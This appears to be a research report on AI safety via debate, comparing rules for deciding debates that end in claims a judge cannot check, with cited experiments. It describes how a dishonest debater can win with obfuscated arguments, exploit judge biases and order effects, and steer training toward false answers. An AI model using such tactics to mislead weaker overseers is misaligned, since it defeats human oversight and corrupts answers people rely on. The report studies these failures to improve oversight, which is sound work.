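# How an AI debate is decided when the judge cannot check the final claim

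## How a debate ends in a claim the judge cannot check

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems on questions that people cannot judge unaided. Two AI systems answer the same question and argue about their answers before a judge, a human or weaker AI model that knows less about the question than either debater. The judge picks a winner, which gets a reward, and the loser gets an equal penalty. Over many debates, both systems learn to argue in whatever way wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*. The method depends on their claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which only experiments could confirm.

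If debate works as intended, a debater who gives a false answer can expect the opponent to find the flaw and show it to the judge, so honest answers earn more reward. One network can play both sides, which keeps them evenly matched. After training, the system can answer without a debate.

The full case for a hard answer may include thousands of smaller claims, far more than a judge can read, so the debaters cover only one path through it. The challenger (the debater who disputes a claim) picks a supporting claim that looks false, and the debate moves to that claim. The author (the debater who made the claim) supports it with smaller claims, and the challenger picks one of those. This narrowing is called recursion. The last claim it reaches is called the leaf claim, and the verdict on the whole debate depends on it.

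An example from Irving and colleagues shows how fast recursion can work. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below one million, and how many of them are below half a million. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too. Bob names a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it again, and after about twenty rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to add, subtract and test that number. But the method depends on Bob knowing which half is wrong at every split, and the theory behind the example assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power.

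*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a more everyday case. An AI system, Alice, writes a change to a program that is too long for an expert to review carefully every time. Bob, the reviewer, says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the function step by step on that input and arrives at the right value. Bob picks the one step in her trace that calls a library of ready-made code and says that the library does not behave as she assumes. She cites its documentation. Bob replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. The dispute can stop there, because the judge can look up the installed version in a minute without understanding the rest of the code.

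A debate can end in an uncheckable leaf, a final claim that the judge can neither confirm nor refute with the time, knowledge and evidence at hand. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of OpenAI's debate research in late 2019, sets out rules under which a debate ends when no objection remains in dispute or when it reaches a fixed depth. The judge then decides the whole debate on the final round. Either condition can be met while the judge still cannot check the last claim. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the original proposal, acknowledged that people might judge badly even after the debaters had narrowed the debate to the simplest fact in dispute.

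### Three kinds of uncheckable leaf

Suppose the dispute over the code had ended in a claim about the library that the judge could not check. Both debaters might know how the library behaves from reading its source code, while the judge cannot read the language and no short explanation would help. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) note that an expert's confidence often comes from concepts and instincts built up over many cases. They think there are far more questions on which an expert is justified in being 90% sure than questions for which the expert could write down, in reasonable time, an argument that a layperson can verify at every step.

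Alternatively, neither debater knows the answer. For example, the program might fail only when two requests arrive in a rare order, and neither Alice nor Bob can work out whether the change handles that order.

The claim may also have no settled answer because its wording is ambiguous. Barnes and colleagues found this in a physics question about an iceberg that contains a bubble of air. "The displacement due to the iceberg" could refer to the ice alone or to the ice and the air, and to the volume under the waterline or to the effect of the weight, so a statement about it could be true on one reading and false on another. A dishonest debater can switch between a reading on which the claim is true but does not support the conclusion and one on which it would support the conclusion but is false, depending on which survives the current challenge.

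These cases need different treatment. If the debaters know the answer, a rule may get them to reveal it, or someone with more expertise than the judge may be able to follow their explanation. If neither knows, no reward will produce the answer. Bob cannot name the false claim even if that is his only way to win, and the most either debater can honestly offer is a degree of confidence. If the claim is ambiguous, somebody has to settle its meaning before an expert can say whether it is true or anyone can check a stated probability against the answer. Barnes and Christiano tried to deal with ambiguity by having debaters argue over which of two answers is better instead of whether a claim is true. They also used cross-examination, in which a debater questions a saved copy of the opponent about what an earlier statement meant.

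The judge would struggle to sort final claims by kind before choosing a rule, because a debater who knows the answer can pretend not to, and one who is guessing can sound sure.

A dishonest debater can use an obfuscated argument, which is an argument for a false conclusion whose error neither debater can locate, though both may know there is one. Barnes and Christiano encountered such arguments in debates between people over physics problems. They describe the arguments as large, with so few flaws that a search through the steps is unlikely to find one. They add that the honest debater must also be unable to convince the judge that any flaw would have been found.

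They build one in formal logic as follows. Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that, as far as anyone can tell, is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". If A is false, her first assertion is false. If A is true, her second assertion is false, because F is false. So exactly one of the two is false, and a person who cannot settle A cannot tell which. She then defends each assertion the same way with a new statement, which gives four claims with one false among them, then eight. Seven rounds give 128 claims, and Alice never needs to know which one is false.

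### What a verdict rule does

A verdict rule turns the final state of a debate into rewards for the two debaters. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' formal version, a procedure takes the exchange and returns a number between −1 and 1. Alice receives that number and Bob receives its negative, so whatever one gains the other loses.

During training, the rule determines the reward, and what matters is how much reward each way of arguing earns on average over many debates. The rule may also be used after training to decide whether to believe a particular answer. In 2025, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, sketched a plan that uses debate for both purposes. Once the trained system has written a research paper, a version of the system trained as a checker debates the paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it is judged true in every debate.

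A judging rule can give debaters a reason to be honest and still produce verdicts that users can't rely on. Barnes and colleagues told their judges to assume that one of the debaters was perfectly honest. They argued that a judge's decisions in debates where both sides lie do not matter for the incentives, because honesty is still the best strategy as long as it beats every lie it meets. They left open how the assumption would affect the actual training of AI models. But a user who relies on the verdict of a debate where both sides lie may still get a false answer.

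The rule for deciding debates that end in an uncheckable claim also affects how debaters begin. They choose their opening claims with the ending in mind, and training reinforces openings that lead to wins. In the code example, if the program's author wins whenever the judge cannot check the final claim, Alice benefits from routing her program through obscure libraries. She makes that choice when she writes the program, before Bob has raised any objection. If the author loses in that situation, Bob benefits from steering every dispute towards a library that the judge cannot inspect. Alice, expecting this, writes only code she can defend in front of the judge, even where better code exists. The rule can have this effect even if few debates ever reach an uncheckable claim, since the debaters may be choosing their arguments to avoid one.

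Irving and colleagues noticed a similar effect of rewarding only wins. A Go player who is behind may start a large fight, which lowers the expected score but raises the chance of winning. A debater who is losing might look for a subtle argument that turns out to matter, or gamble on a misleading one. They suggested that having the judge give graded scores, anywhere from −1 to 1, could make the gamble less attractive, but this would require more of the judge.

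### The interval argument and the true proof

This report uses two invented debates to compare verdict rules on the same material. In both, a debater scores +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

In the first, the interval argument, Alice falsely claims that a very large number N is prime. N is the product of two different primes that neither debater knows. Alice divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of N into 128 intervals and claims, for each interval, that no number in it divides N. If all 128 claims were true, N would be prime, because every composite number has a divisor other than 1 that is no larger than its square root. Exactly one claim is false, because N's only divisors besides 1 and itself are the two primes, and only the smaller one is below the square root. Alice chooses the boundaries so that, as far as either debater can tell, each interval is equally likely to contain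 the smaller prime.

Bob knows that N is composite. Fast tests can show this without revealing N's divisors. For example, if N is prime and *a* is any whole number from 1 to N − 1, then *a* raised to the power N − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. A single *a* that leaves a different remainder therefore proves that N is composite. No efficient method of finding the divisors is known, and the security of RSA encryption depends on this.

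So Bob must guess which interval has the false claim. Whether he picks one directly or halves the list seven times, he finds the false claim in one debate out of 128 on average. In the prime-counting debate, by contrast, he could tell at each split which half was wrong.

In the second debate, the true proof, Alice is honest. She gives a proof with 128 steps, all of them correct, and the conclusion depends on every step. The proof might show, for example, that a primality test works. Bob says that one of the steps is probably wrong but that he cannot tell which.

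The judge cannot check any single claim in the interval argument or any single step in the true proof. The judge also cannot follow Bob's primality test; otherwise Bob would run it and win. The two debates therefore look nearly the same to the judge. In each, a long argument has an author who stands by every part of it and a challenger who insists that something in it is wrong but cannot say what. But a correct verdict gives Alice −1 in the interval argument and +1 in the true proof.

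The factoring example comes from Barnes and Christiano, who used two claims, one about the divisors below some number X and one about those above it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the version with many intervals. Barnes and Christiano thought this particular trick would be too easy to recognise to defeat debate in practice. An honest debater might persuade the judge that finding a divisor is far harder than finding a mistake in a proof about primality tests. The judge would then treat a failure to find an error as some evidence for the proof, but as very little evidence for the claims about the intervals. The example assumes that the judge cannot tell the two cases apart so that it can represent less obvious arguments, like those Barnes and Christiano found in physics.

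### Seven rules for the last step

Published protocols and experiments contain seven ways of ending a debate at an uncheckable leaf.

1. The judge guesses, and the side that seems more likely to be right wins.
2. An unrefuted claim stands, so that Alice wins unless Bob can exhibit a flaw.
3. The debate ends in a tie, and neither debater gains anything over the other.
4. An outside source settles the leaf claim; in the theory of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, that source is a human-judgement oracle, which *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* defines as one that returns a human's answer in a single step.
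5. The author of the claim loses, because it was for the author to offer something that the judge could check.
6. Both debaters state how probable they think the claim is, and a formula scores the accuracy of those probabilities.
7. Bob gives a probability for each of Alice's claims, and Alice has to show where one of his probabilities is wrong and in which direction.

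## Letting the judge guess

In the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues, the judge reads the whole debate and picks a winner. They suggested an instruction as loose as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." They intended a debate to continue until it reached a statement that the judge could assess correctly, at which point the losing debater would give up. But they also capped the number of statements, so a debate can end on a claim the judge can't check, and the judge must still pick a winner. They wanted judges to reward a debater who showed that a question was too hard to settle, but the debater would have to convince the same judge of that. Otherwise the judge picks whichever side seems more likely to be right.

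### The pixel experiment

Irving and colleagues tried this rule on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They first trained a neural network, the judge, to name a digit from only six bright pixels picked at random. It was right on 59.4% of new images, and a second judge that saw only four pixels was right on 48.2%.

They then kept the judge fixed and showed the full image to two debaters. One had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one, and both named their digit at the start. They took turns revealing one bright pixel each until the judge had six, or four in the smaller version. Neither could misreport a pixel, but the liar could pick pixels that suggested the wrong digit. The debater whose digit the judge scored higher won. The honest debater won on 88.9% of images when the judge saw six pixels and 85.2% when it saw four.

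The figures with and without debate come from slightly different tasks. The judge chose among ten digits without a debate but between only two with one. However, the researchers tried all nine possible lies on every image and counted a win for the liar if any worked. In a harder version, the liar didn't have to name a digit and won whenever the judge's favourite among all ten was wrong. The honest player then won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four, still better than the judge's accuracy with random pixels.

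The judge in this experiment always guessed from fragments of the image, and its guesses improved because an honest debater chose half of them. Most of the lies that worked were of a few kinds, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that these lies worked because debaters could show only bright pixels. An honest debater could otherwise have ruled out an 8 by showing a dark pixel where an 8 would have a stroke. So the guess was least reliable where the honest side couldn't show the judge the deciding evidence.

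### OpenAI's arbitration rule

By late 2019, OpenAI's team was running debates between people about physics problems. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time with at most ten minutes to read and decide. Barnes and colleagues gave the judges a more exact procedure, which they called arbitration, for the end of a debate.

In each round, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. Both support their positions and then object to parts of each other's arguments. A debater can challenge an objection or concede it, in which case it becomes part of that debater's own argument. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the depth limit, the maximum number of further rounds, falls by one. As a precaution, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

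Arbitration starts when the depth limit reaches zero or no challenged objection remains. The judge then follows these steps:

1. Read the transcript of every round, but concentrate on the last one and use the others mainly to understand what its claims mean.
2. Assume that both debaters are trying to persuade, and that exactly one of them is also trying to be helpful and truthful.
3. If the debaters stopped before the depth limit because they had conceded every objection, assume that each conceded objection would probably have turned out to be valid in a debate. Assume also that nobody has left out an obvious objection to any other claim.
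4. Decide whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection added or without it. If the objection improves it, the objecting debater wins the whole debate.

The third step does not help with an uncheckable leaf at the depth limit, because it applies only if the debaters stopped early. At the limit, the judge can rely only on a personal opinion of the last claim and the assumption that one side is honest. In *How should AI debate be judged?*, abramdemski (2020) asked for a judging rule. Christiano replied that the judge should give a best guess if no time is left. If time is left and there are no challenges, the judge should answer as if each debater could have defended every statement in a slightly shorter debate.

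By assuming that one debater is honest, the judge can look for a lie instead of weighing two long cases. A debater caught misleading the judge loses, and the judge can accept whatever both sides agree on. The assumption will sometimes be false, but the team thought this harmless as long as an honest debater beats any liar more than half the time. If both debaters are lying, at least one wins no more than half the time and would win more often by being honest. Two liars therefore can't be at equilibrium, the point in training where neither debater can gain by changing strategy.

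But this argument is only about where training ends. Barnes and colleagues worried that a judge who reliably rewards only complete honesty gives a lying debater no reason to lie a little less, so training might never reach the honest strategy. The argument also depends on honesty winning more than half the time, which it may not do when the judge cannot check the final claim.

They were also fairly sure that the third step was wrong about conceded objections. In their example, a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising any objection that has a better than 10% chance of success, because a challenged objection can decide the whole debate. The honest debater should challenge the objection only if that gives a better chance of winning than conceding.

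Suppose the objection would succeed 15% of the time, so challenging it gives the honest debater an 85% chance of winning. If conceding it leaves an 88% chance, the honest debater concedes. The judge, following the instructions, then believes the objection is probably valid, although it would have failed 85% of the time. But if the judge takes concessions this seriously, conceding may leave less than an 88% chance, and challenging may be the better choice. So the right way to interpret a concession depends on how the debaters expect the judge to interpret it. Barnes and colleagues had not solved this problem.

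### Rewarding debaters by the judge's confidence

When the judge only names a winner, the winning debater earns the same reward whether the judge is 51% or 99% sure. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes a graded version in which the debaters' training rewards depend on the judge's stated confidence. If the judge is 75% confident in answer A, the debater arguing for A gets a small reward and the opponent gets a small penalty.

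One simple formula gives Alice a score of 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the judge's confidence in her side, and gives Bob the negative of that. Alice scores 0.5 if the judge's confidence is 75% and 0 if it is 50%. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) uses a more general formula. Each debater answers with a number between 0 and 1. A debater's score is the distance between the opponent's answer and the judge's final belief, minus the distance between the debater's own answer and that belief. If Alice answers 1, Bob answers 0 and the judge's final belief is *p*, Alice scores *p* − (1 − *p*), which is again 2*p* − 1.

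Bowman wanted judges to be confident only after seeing a fully satisfactory case. A judge who thinks one side argued much better but left important questions open can stay at 50-50, which rewards neither debater, as in a tie. Bowman accepted that many debates would end without an answer, as long as any answers they did produce were right.

Michael, Mahdi, Rein and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested this kind of debate with people in all the roles. The debaters could read a long story, and the judge had to answer a question about it from the short passages they quoted. The researchers relaxed a restriction the 2018 proposal had placed on judges, because even strong human debaters make mistakes, such as misreading the story. According to Bowman, judges were right about 84% of the time in the later stages of the months-long study. They still confidently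 chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions, though they could stay undecided.

Graded rewards also depend on the judge's calibration, meaning how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate* described an earlier experiment in which an AI judge heard from a single adviser and believed it about 90% of the time. A follow-up study trained a calibrated judge. Without calibration, a graded reward mostly teaches debaters which kinds of claim the judge trusts too easily.

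### What debaters learn from a guessing judge

If the judge guesses, each debater benefits from ending the debate on a claim where the guess will favour their side. In the dispute over code, the judge may believe that popular libraries usually work as documented. Alice then benefits from making her program depend on a popular library, and Bob benefits from moving the argument to a library with a reputation for bugs, though neither choice has much to do with whether the program works.

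Irving and colleagues worried about a similar problem, belief bias, which is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion already seems right. They expected the best debaters to use strategies that influence this bias, which would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to increase. They suggested taking a majority vote of several judges, or giving more weight to judges who do better on tests. But a vote would not remove a bias that most judges share.

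A judge cannot reliably guess whether the final claim is true from how often claims of its kind are true, because the opponent, Bob, chose it. Suppose that half of all 128-step arguments contain exactly one false step and the rest contain none. Then one step in 256 is false, and a judge who sees a randomly chosen step should be almost certain that it is true. But the judge sees the step that Bob picked. That step is false half the time if Bob always finds the false step when there is one, but only one time in 256 if he picks at random. In general, if he finds an existing error with probability *r*, the step he picks is false with probability *r*/2.

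To set the right probability, the judge needs to know how good Bob is at finding errors in this particular argument. If the judge overestimates Bob and assumes that he never misses an error, the chance that his chosen step is false equals the chance that the argument was flawed in the first place, which is one half here. The debate then leaves the judge's opinion unchanged, and Bob can benefit from the assumption by pointing at any step.

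Bowman planned to train judges extensively on questions with known answers. Such judges could learn how often a disputed leaf is false. But that rate would change as the debaters improved, and it would differ for arguments whose errors Bob can't find.

Kovařík and Carey studied a judge who ignores this selection effect. In their model, the world is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and the answer to a question depends on some of them. In each of *N* rounds, each debater reveals one number. The judge knows how likely each possible world is and updates correctly on every number, but treats the numbers as if nobody had chosen which to reveal. If the answer depends on at most *N* numbers, an honest debater can reveal them all, and the true answer is the best one to give.

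If the answer depends on one more number than the honest debater can reveal, the judge can be as wrong as possible. For example, suppose the answer is 1 if *N* + 1 particular numbers are all exactly 1, and 0 otherwise. Here, all of them are 1. The honest debater reveals *N* of them, and the opponent reveals irrelevant ones. The judge thinks the last number could be anything between 0 and 1, and so has zero probability of being exactly 1. The judge therefore concludes that the answer is 0. A long proof is similar, since one wrong step is enough to make it fail.

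A dishonest debater can also use up the honest debater's turns. In one of Kovařík and Carey's examples, the dishonest debater reveals an unlikely fact that seems to ruin the honest debater's case. The honest debater then has to use a turn to reveal an equally unlikely fact that repairs it. After enough of these exchanges, the judge runs out of patience and goes with a first impression.

"AI safety via debate" suggests a check that doesn't require knowing the right answer, which is to run the debate again with the speaking order reversed. If the rewards change a lot, the result probably doesn't reflect which answer is true. The pixel experiment fits this pattern, because the version in which the honest debater won less often also depended more on the order. With six pixels and a liar who had to name a digit, the honest debater won 87.4% of the time when going first and 90.4% when the liar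 went first. When the liar didn't have to name a digit, the figures were 67.4% and 81.5%.

### How AI judges use a critic

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied how AI judges behave when they can see everything but find the question hard. They used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it, and the same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Since the critic could agree with the proposer, both debaters could win or both could lose.

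The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears only the proposer. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. They also reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had done its own checking.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
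|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped three of the five judges. The other two results are too close to zero to count as effects, although the experiment could have missed gains of up to about 3 to 5 points. The first gain in the table shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt. In the three successful pairings, nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening message rather than later rounds of argument.

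The judges also had different biases before hearing any argument. Qwen3.5-35B and Gemini 3 Flash approved too many wrong solutions, while Opus 4.5 rejected too many correct ones. After the critic's first message, Qwen3.5-35B approved wrong solutions 35 percentage points less often, and Gemini 3 Flash 20.5 points less often. Opus 4.5 approved correct solutions 33.3 points more often, but also approved wrong ones 8.5 points more often. If judges' biases also differ on claims they can't check, the same leaf could favour its author before one judge and the challenger before another, and debaters would learn the habits of whichever model was judging them.

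In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the judge checked less once a critic was present. It summarised what the critic said instead of testing it. Both judges checked least often when they saw only the solution and the critic's opening message. The checking rate fell from 67% with the solution alone to 16% with that message added for gpt-oss-20B, and from 61% to 25% for Qwen3-4B.

Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. Neither condition held in either of the failed pairings, so the experiment can't show how much each one matters, and five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. A further test supports the first condition. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, the gain fell from 14.0 points to 3.3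 because the larger judge did much better without a critic.

All these tasks had answers a judge could at least partly check, for example by tracing a program on a sample input. The three judges that benefited from debate did this kind of checking almost every time. A judge can't do this at an uncheckable leaf, so their results give little reason to expect debate to improve a pure guess.

### The interval argument and the true proof

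Suppose the judge gives each claim in the interval argument, and each step in the true proof, a 127/128 chance of being true. In the interval argument, Bob picks one of Alice's 128 claims, and one time in 128 he picks the false one. The judge can't tell when this happens, so Alice wins every time, even though N is not prime. In the true proof, Bob picks a correct step and Alice rightly wins.

Graded reward gives almost the same result. Alice gets 2 × 127/128 − 1, or about 0.98, in both debates, and Bob gets about −0.98. A correct verdict would have given her −1 in the interval argument. OpenAI's assumption that exactly one debater is honest doesn't help either, because Bob is the honest one in the first debate and Alice is in the second.

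In the interval argument, the judge is right about how likely the leaf is to be true but wrong to let the leaf decide the whole argument. If each of 128 steps has a 127/128 chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true could be anything from 0 to 127/128. It is 0 if there is always exactly one false step, as in the interval argument. If the steps are independent, it is (127/128)^128, or about 37%. It reaches 127/128 only if the steps are either all true or all false.

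Graded reward also encourages Alice to make a false argument longer. If one of her *n* claims is false and the judge gives each claim a 1 − 1/*n* chance of being true, she earns 1 − 2/*n*. She earns nothing with two claims, 0.5 with four, and about 0.998 with 1,024. With a plain verdict, she wins whenever she makes more than two claims. She would also win under a rule that accepts every unrefuted claim, which doesn't require the judge to give a probability.

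Bob is right that N is not prime, but he loses whenever he says so. The 2018 proposal allows both debaters to give the same answer. If Bob also says that N is prime, he can expect to win about half the time against an equally skilled opponent. Training on debates like this one would therefore push both debaters towards the false answer.

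## Letting an unrefuted claim stand

A judge who would otherwise have to guess can leave it to the challenger to show that something is wrong. If Bob cannot show a flaw in Alice's argument, the judge assumes the argument is correct and Alice wins. Barnes and colleagues describe this as the default in OpenAI's debates between people. Their arbitration rule includes a version of this default by requiring judges to assume that nobody has left out an obvious objection.

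Letting an unrefuted claim stand is easier for the judge than guessing whether it is true, because the judge only has to recognise a flaw when Bob shows one. But Bob's failure to show a flaw is evidence for Alice's claim only if he would have shown one had it existed.

### Debaters with unlimited computing power

In the theory behind debate, Bob always finds the flaw if there is one, as he does in the prime-counting debate. If Alice's claim is false but would follow from the smaller claims she offers in support, at least one of those must be false too. With unlimited computing power, Bob can challenge a false claim at every step until the debate reaches one that the judge can check, and Alice loses. If her original claim is true, she can choose true supporting claims at every step, so Bob has no flaw to find and she wins.

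Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this for PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer using memory that grows only moderately with the length of the question, however long the calculation takes. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick calculations will reach the right verdict on every such question. Barnes and Christiano report that cross-examination extends the result to NEXP, a larger class that includes questions whose proofs may be exponentially long.

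This reasoning fails when the judge can't check the final claim, even if Bob knows everything, because he has to show the judge the flaw as well as find it. In the code dispute, if the judge can't read the library's source code, Bob has nothing to show, so Alice wins.

Real debaters also can't find every flaw. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) notes that the theorem requires Bob to determine which of Alice's claims are false, and that this may take far more computing power than Alice needed to produce them. In a general example from Barnes and colleagues, the debaters disagree about whether any string of ones and zeros has a certain property. The honest debater has a good argument that such a string exists but doesn't know which string it is. The dishonest debater divides all possible strings into groups and denies that any group contains such a string. The honest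 debater can only pick a group at random, as Bob does in the interval argument.

### The physics debates

Barnes and colleagues took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky problems that need little mathematics. One problem is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The debaters understood the physics well, but the judges did not. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended an answer that was clearly worse.

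The debaters first argued in free text. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not decide reliably, because the dishonest debater could dodge questions and draw attention away from weak points. The team then moved to a structured format with recursion, in which each argument had two to four supporting claims and at most 250 characters. The team set its 90% target because it wanted honesty to have an obvious advantage, not one that only a statistical comparison would reveal.

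The researchers also chose questions that should have suited debate. They had trouble with one about slinkies, for example, because videos showed what happened but nobody on the team could find a compelling explanation. When they later recruited judges online, they accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

Despite these precautions, Barnes and Christiano found that for every physics question they had been studying, they could construct an argument for the wrong answer with an error that the honest debater could not locate. They published examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. There seemed to be no easy way to find the error without looking at every claim, and the early splits did not show which half contained it.

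This was the researchers' own assessment of a small set of problems. When a reader asked whether they had shown the arguments to other experts to test whether the errors could be found, one of the researchers replied that they had not done so systematically. The finding is therefore good evidence that a dishonest expert can often stump an equally informed opponent, but it doesn't show how often an expert new to the argument would find the error.

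In an earlier case, Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. As the honest debater, she believed that the distances had to be equal if no energy was lost to friction, since otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she could appeal to the Bernoulli principle. In a fluid that flows at a constant height without losing energy, the pressure is lower where the flow is faster. This seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure, which would make its water squirt further. She was fairly sure that this argument was wrong, but she couldn't say which step was at fault, so under the default it would stand.

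A judge might have found the perpetual motion argument simpler and more convincing. Barnes and colleagues didn't want to depend on that, because the judge would have had to weigh two whole arguments. They expected judging one small claim to work better in fields the judge doesn't understand. They feared that a dishonest debater could use such arguments to force a draw, but under their own default of letting an unrefuted claim stand, the dishonest debater wins outright.

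### One false claim among 128

The formal example in which Alice defends a false claim F shows how an error can become so hard to find. Alice supports F with a statement A and "if A, then F", but she can't support every later claim in exactly this way. If A is true and she supports it with a false statement B and "if B, then A", she adds another false claim for Bob to find.

Barnes and Christiano use a different pair for the later rounds. To support any claim X, Alice picks a statement B that nobody can settle. She then asserts "B ⇒ X" and "(B ⇒ X) ⇒ X", where the arrow means "if the first, then the second". X follows from the two together. In formal logic, a statement with an arrow is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false, so there are four cases:

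| X | B | B ⇒ X | (B ⇒ X) ⇒ X |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True |
| True | False | True | True |
| False | True | False | True |
| False | False | True | False |

A true claim gets two true supporting claims, and a false claim gets one true and one false. If the debate starts with a false claim, the number of false claims stays at one while the total doubles every round, so after *d* rounds one claim in 2^*d* is false.

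Which half contains the false claim depends on whether B is true. As far as either debater can tell, B is equally likely to be true or false, so Bob has an even chance of choosing the right half at each split. His chance of reaching the false claim after seven splits is (1/2)^7, or 1/128. The judge can confirm at every split that Alice's reasoning is valid, which makes her case look better without helping Bob find the false claim.

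An argument may contain several errors and still be hard to refute. Barnes and colleagues describe a counting problem similar to the debate about prime numbers. Both debaters know the true total and can count exactly over short ranges, but they can only estimate over long ones. Suppose Alice's total is too high by eight, and she spreads the excess evenly each time she splits a range. Bob's estimates are too rough to help him choose between the ranges. After three splits, each range has an excess of about one, and if the splitting continues, most ranges contain no error. After seven splits, Bob has roughly a one in 16 chance of reaching an error. In general, he will probably miss every error if the number of splits is much larger than the base-2 logarithm of the number of errors.

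Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also describes the problem as one where Bob can do no better than guess at random. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls this problem the main way a debate could fail to reach the verdict that a full examination of the argument would give.

### Why honest arguments look the same

Every step that anyone checks in an honest argument is correct, but so are almost all the steps in an obfuscated one. Suppose the judge could check individual steps, and thinks a 128-step argument is equally likely to contain no false steps or exactly one. If the judge checks ten random steps and finds them all correct, confidence in the argument should rise only from 50% to 52%. To reach 90%, the judge would have to check 114 steps and find no errors.

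Barnes and Christiano looked for other ways to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. An obfuscated argument usually differs from the reasoning that led the debater to an answer, but an honest expert who relied on intuition also has to construct a separate argument for the judge. Obfuscated arguments are also long and require many claims to all be true, but many honest arguments share both features.

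To make the comparison, they wrote out parts of the honest arguments for some of their physics questions. Each tree already had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded. For a question called "Three bergs", they had written more than 20 claims and reached the end of only one branch. They thought the honest debater would probably lose if the judge had to decide one of the claims along the way, and would need to go back and restructure that part of the argument.

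The debaters barely disagreed at the ends of the branches, where the largest gap was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. Such small gaps matter because if 30 independent claims each have a 96% chance of being true, there is only about a 29% chance that all of them are. A dishonest challenger can therefore cast doubt on a true conclusion without making any one claim look weak. The unrefuted-claim default protects an honest author from this tactic because vague doubt doesn't count as a flaw.

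### Debating whether an argument is obfuscated

If Bob can't find the error in Alice's argument, he could instead argue that nobody should expect him to find it in an argument of that kind. The judge would then decide whether Bob is right. A reader suggested this to Barnes and Christiano, and one of the researchers agreed that it was the obvious next step.

It might well work for the interval argument, because the difficulty of finding divisors is well known. In physics, an expert's suspicion is often harder to explain. Someone who has solved many problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another will be cleaner. The researcher doubted that a debate could convey this kind of knowledge. An argument can look suspicious to every expert and still succeed if nobody can explain to the judge why.

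A dishonest Bob can make the same accusation against the true proof, saying that its 128 steps conceal an error that nobody could be expected to find. Alice then has to convince the judge that someone would have found an error in a proof like hers, which may require another long argument. The suggestion helps only if it is easier for the judge to assess how hard an error would be to find than to assess the original claims. This may be true in parts of mathematics, but the physics debates suggest that it isn't true in general.

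### Short arguments and robust arguments

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if picking claims at random would be likely to expose an error. This is possible if the argument is short enough to search for a single false claim, or if it is robust, meaning that its conclusion holds unless many of its claims are false.

In Li and colleagues' example of a robust argument, Alice defends a claim by saying that most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it, and she lists two thirds of them. If fewer than half really do, she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob can pick a paper at random from her list and have at least a one in four chance of catching a mistake. But if Alice lists only 50 papers out of 99, a single mistake removes her majority, and Bob may have to check all 50.

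They measure this fragility with a number called *ρ* (rho). If Alice's conclusion is false, Bob can choose a claim to examine with at least a 1/*ρ* chance that it is false. In the example with two thirds of the papers, *ρ* is 4. For an argument that needs all *n* of its claims to be true, *ρ* is *n*.

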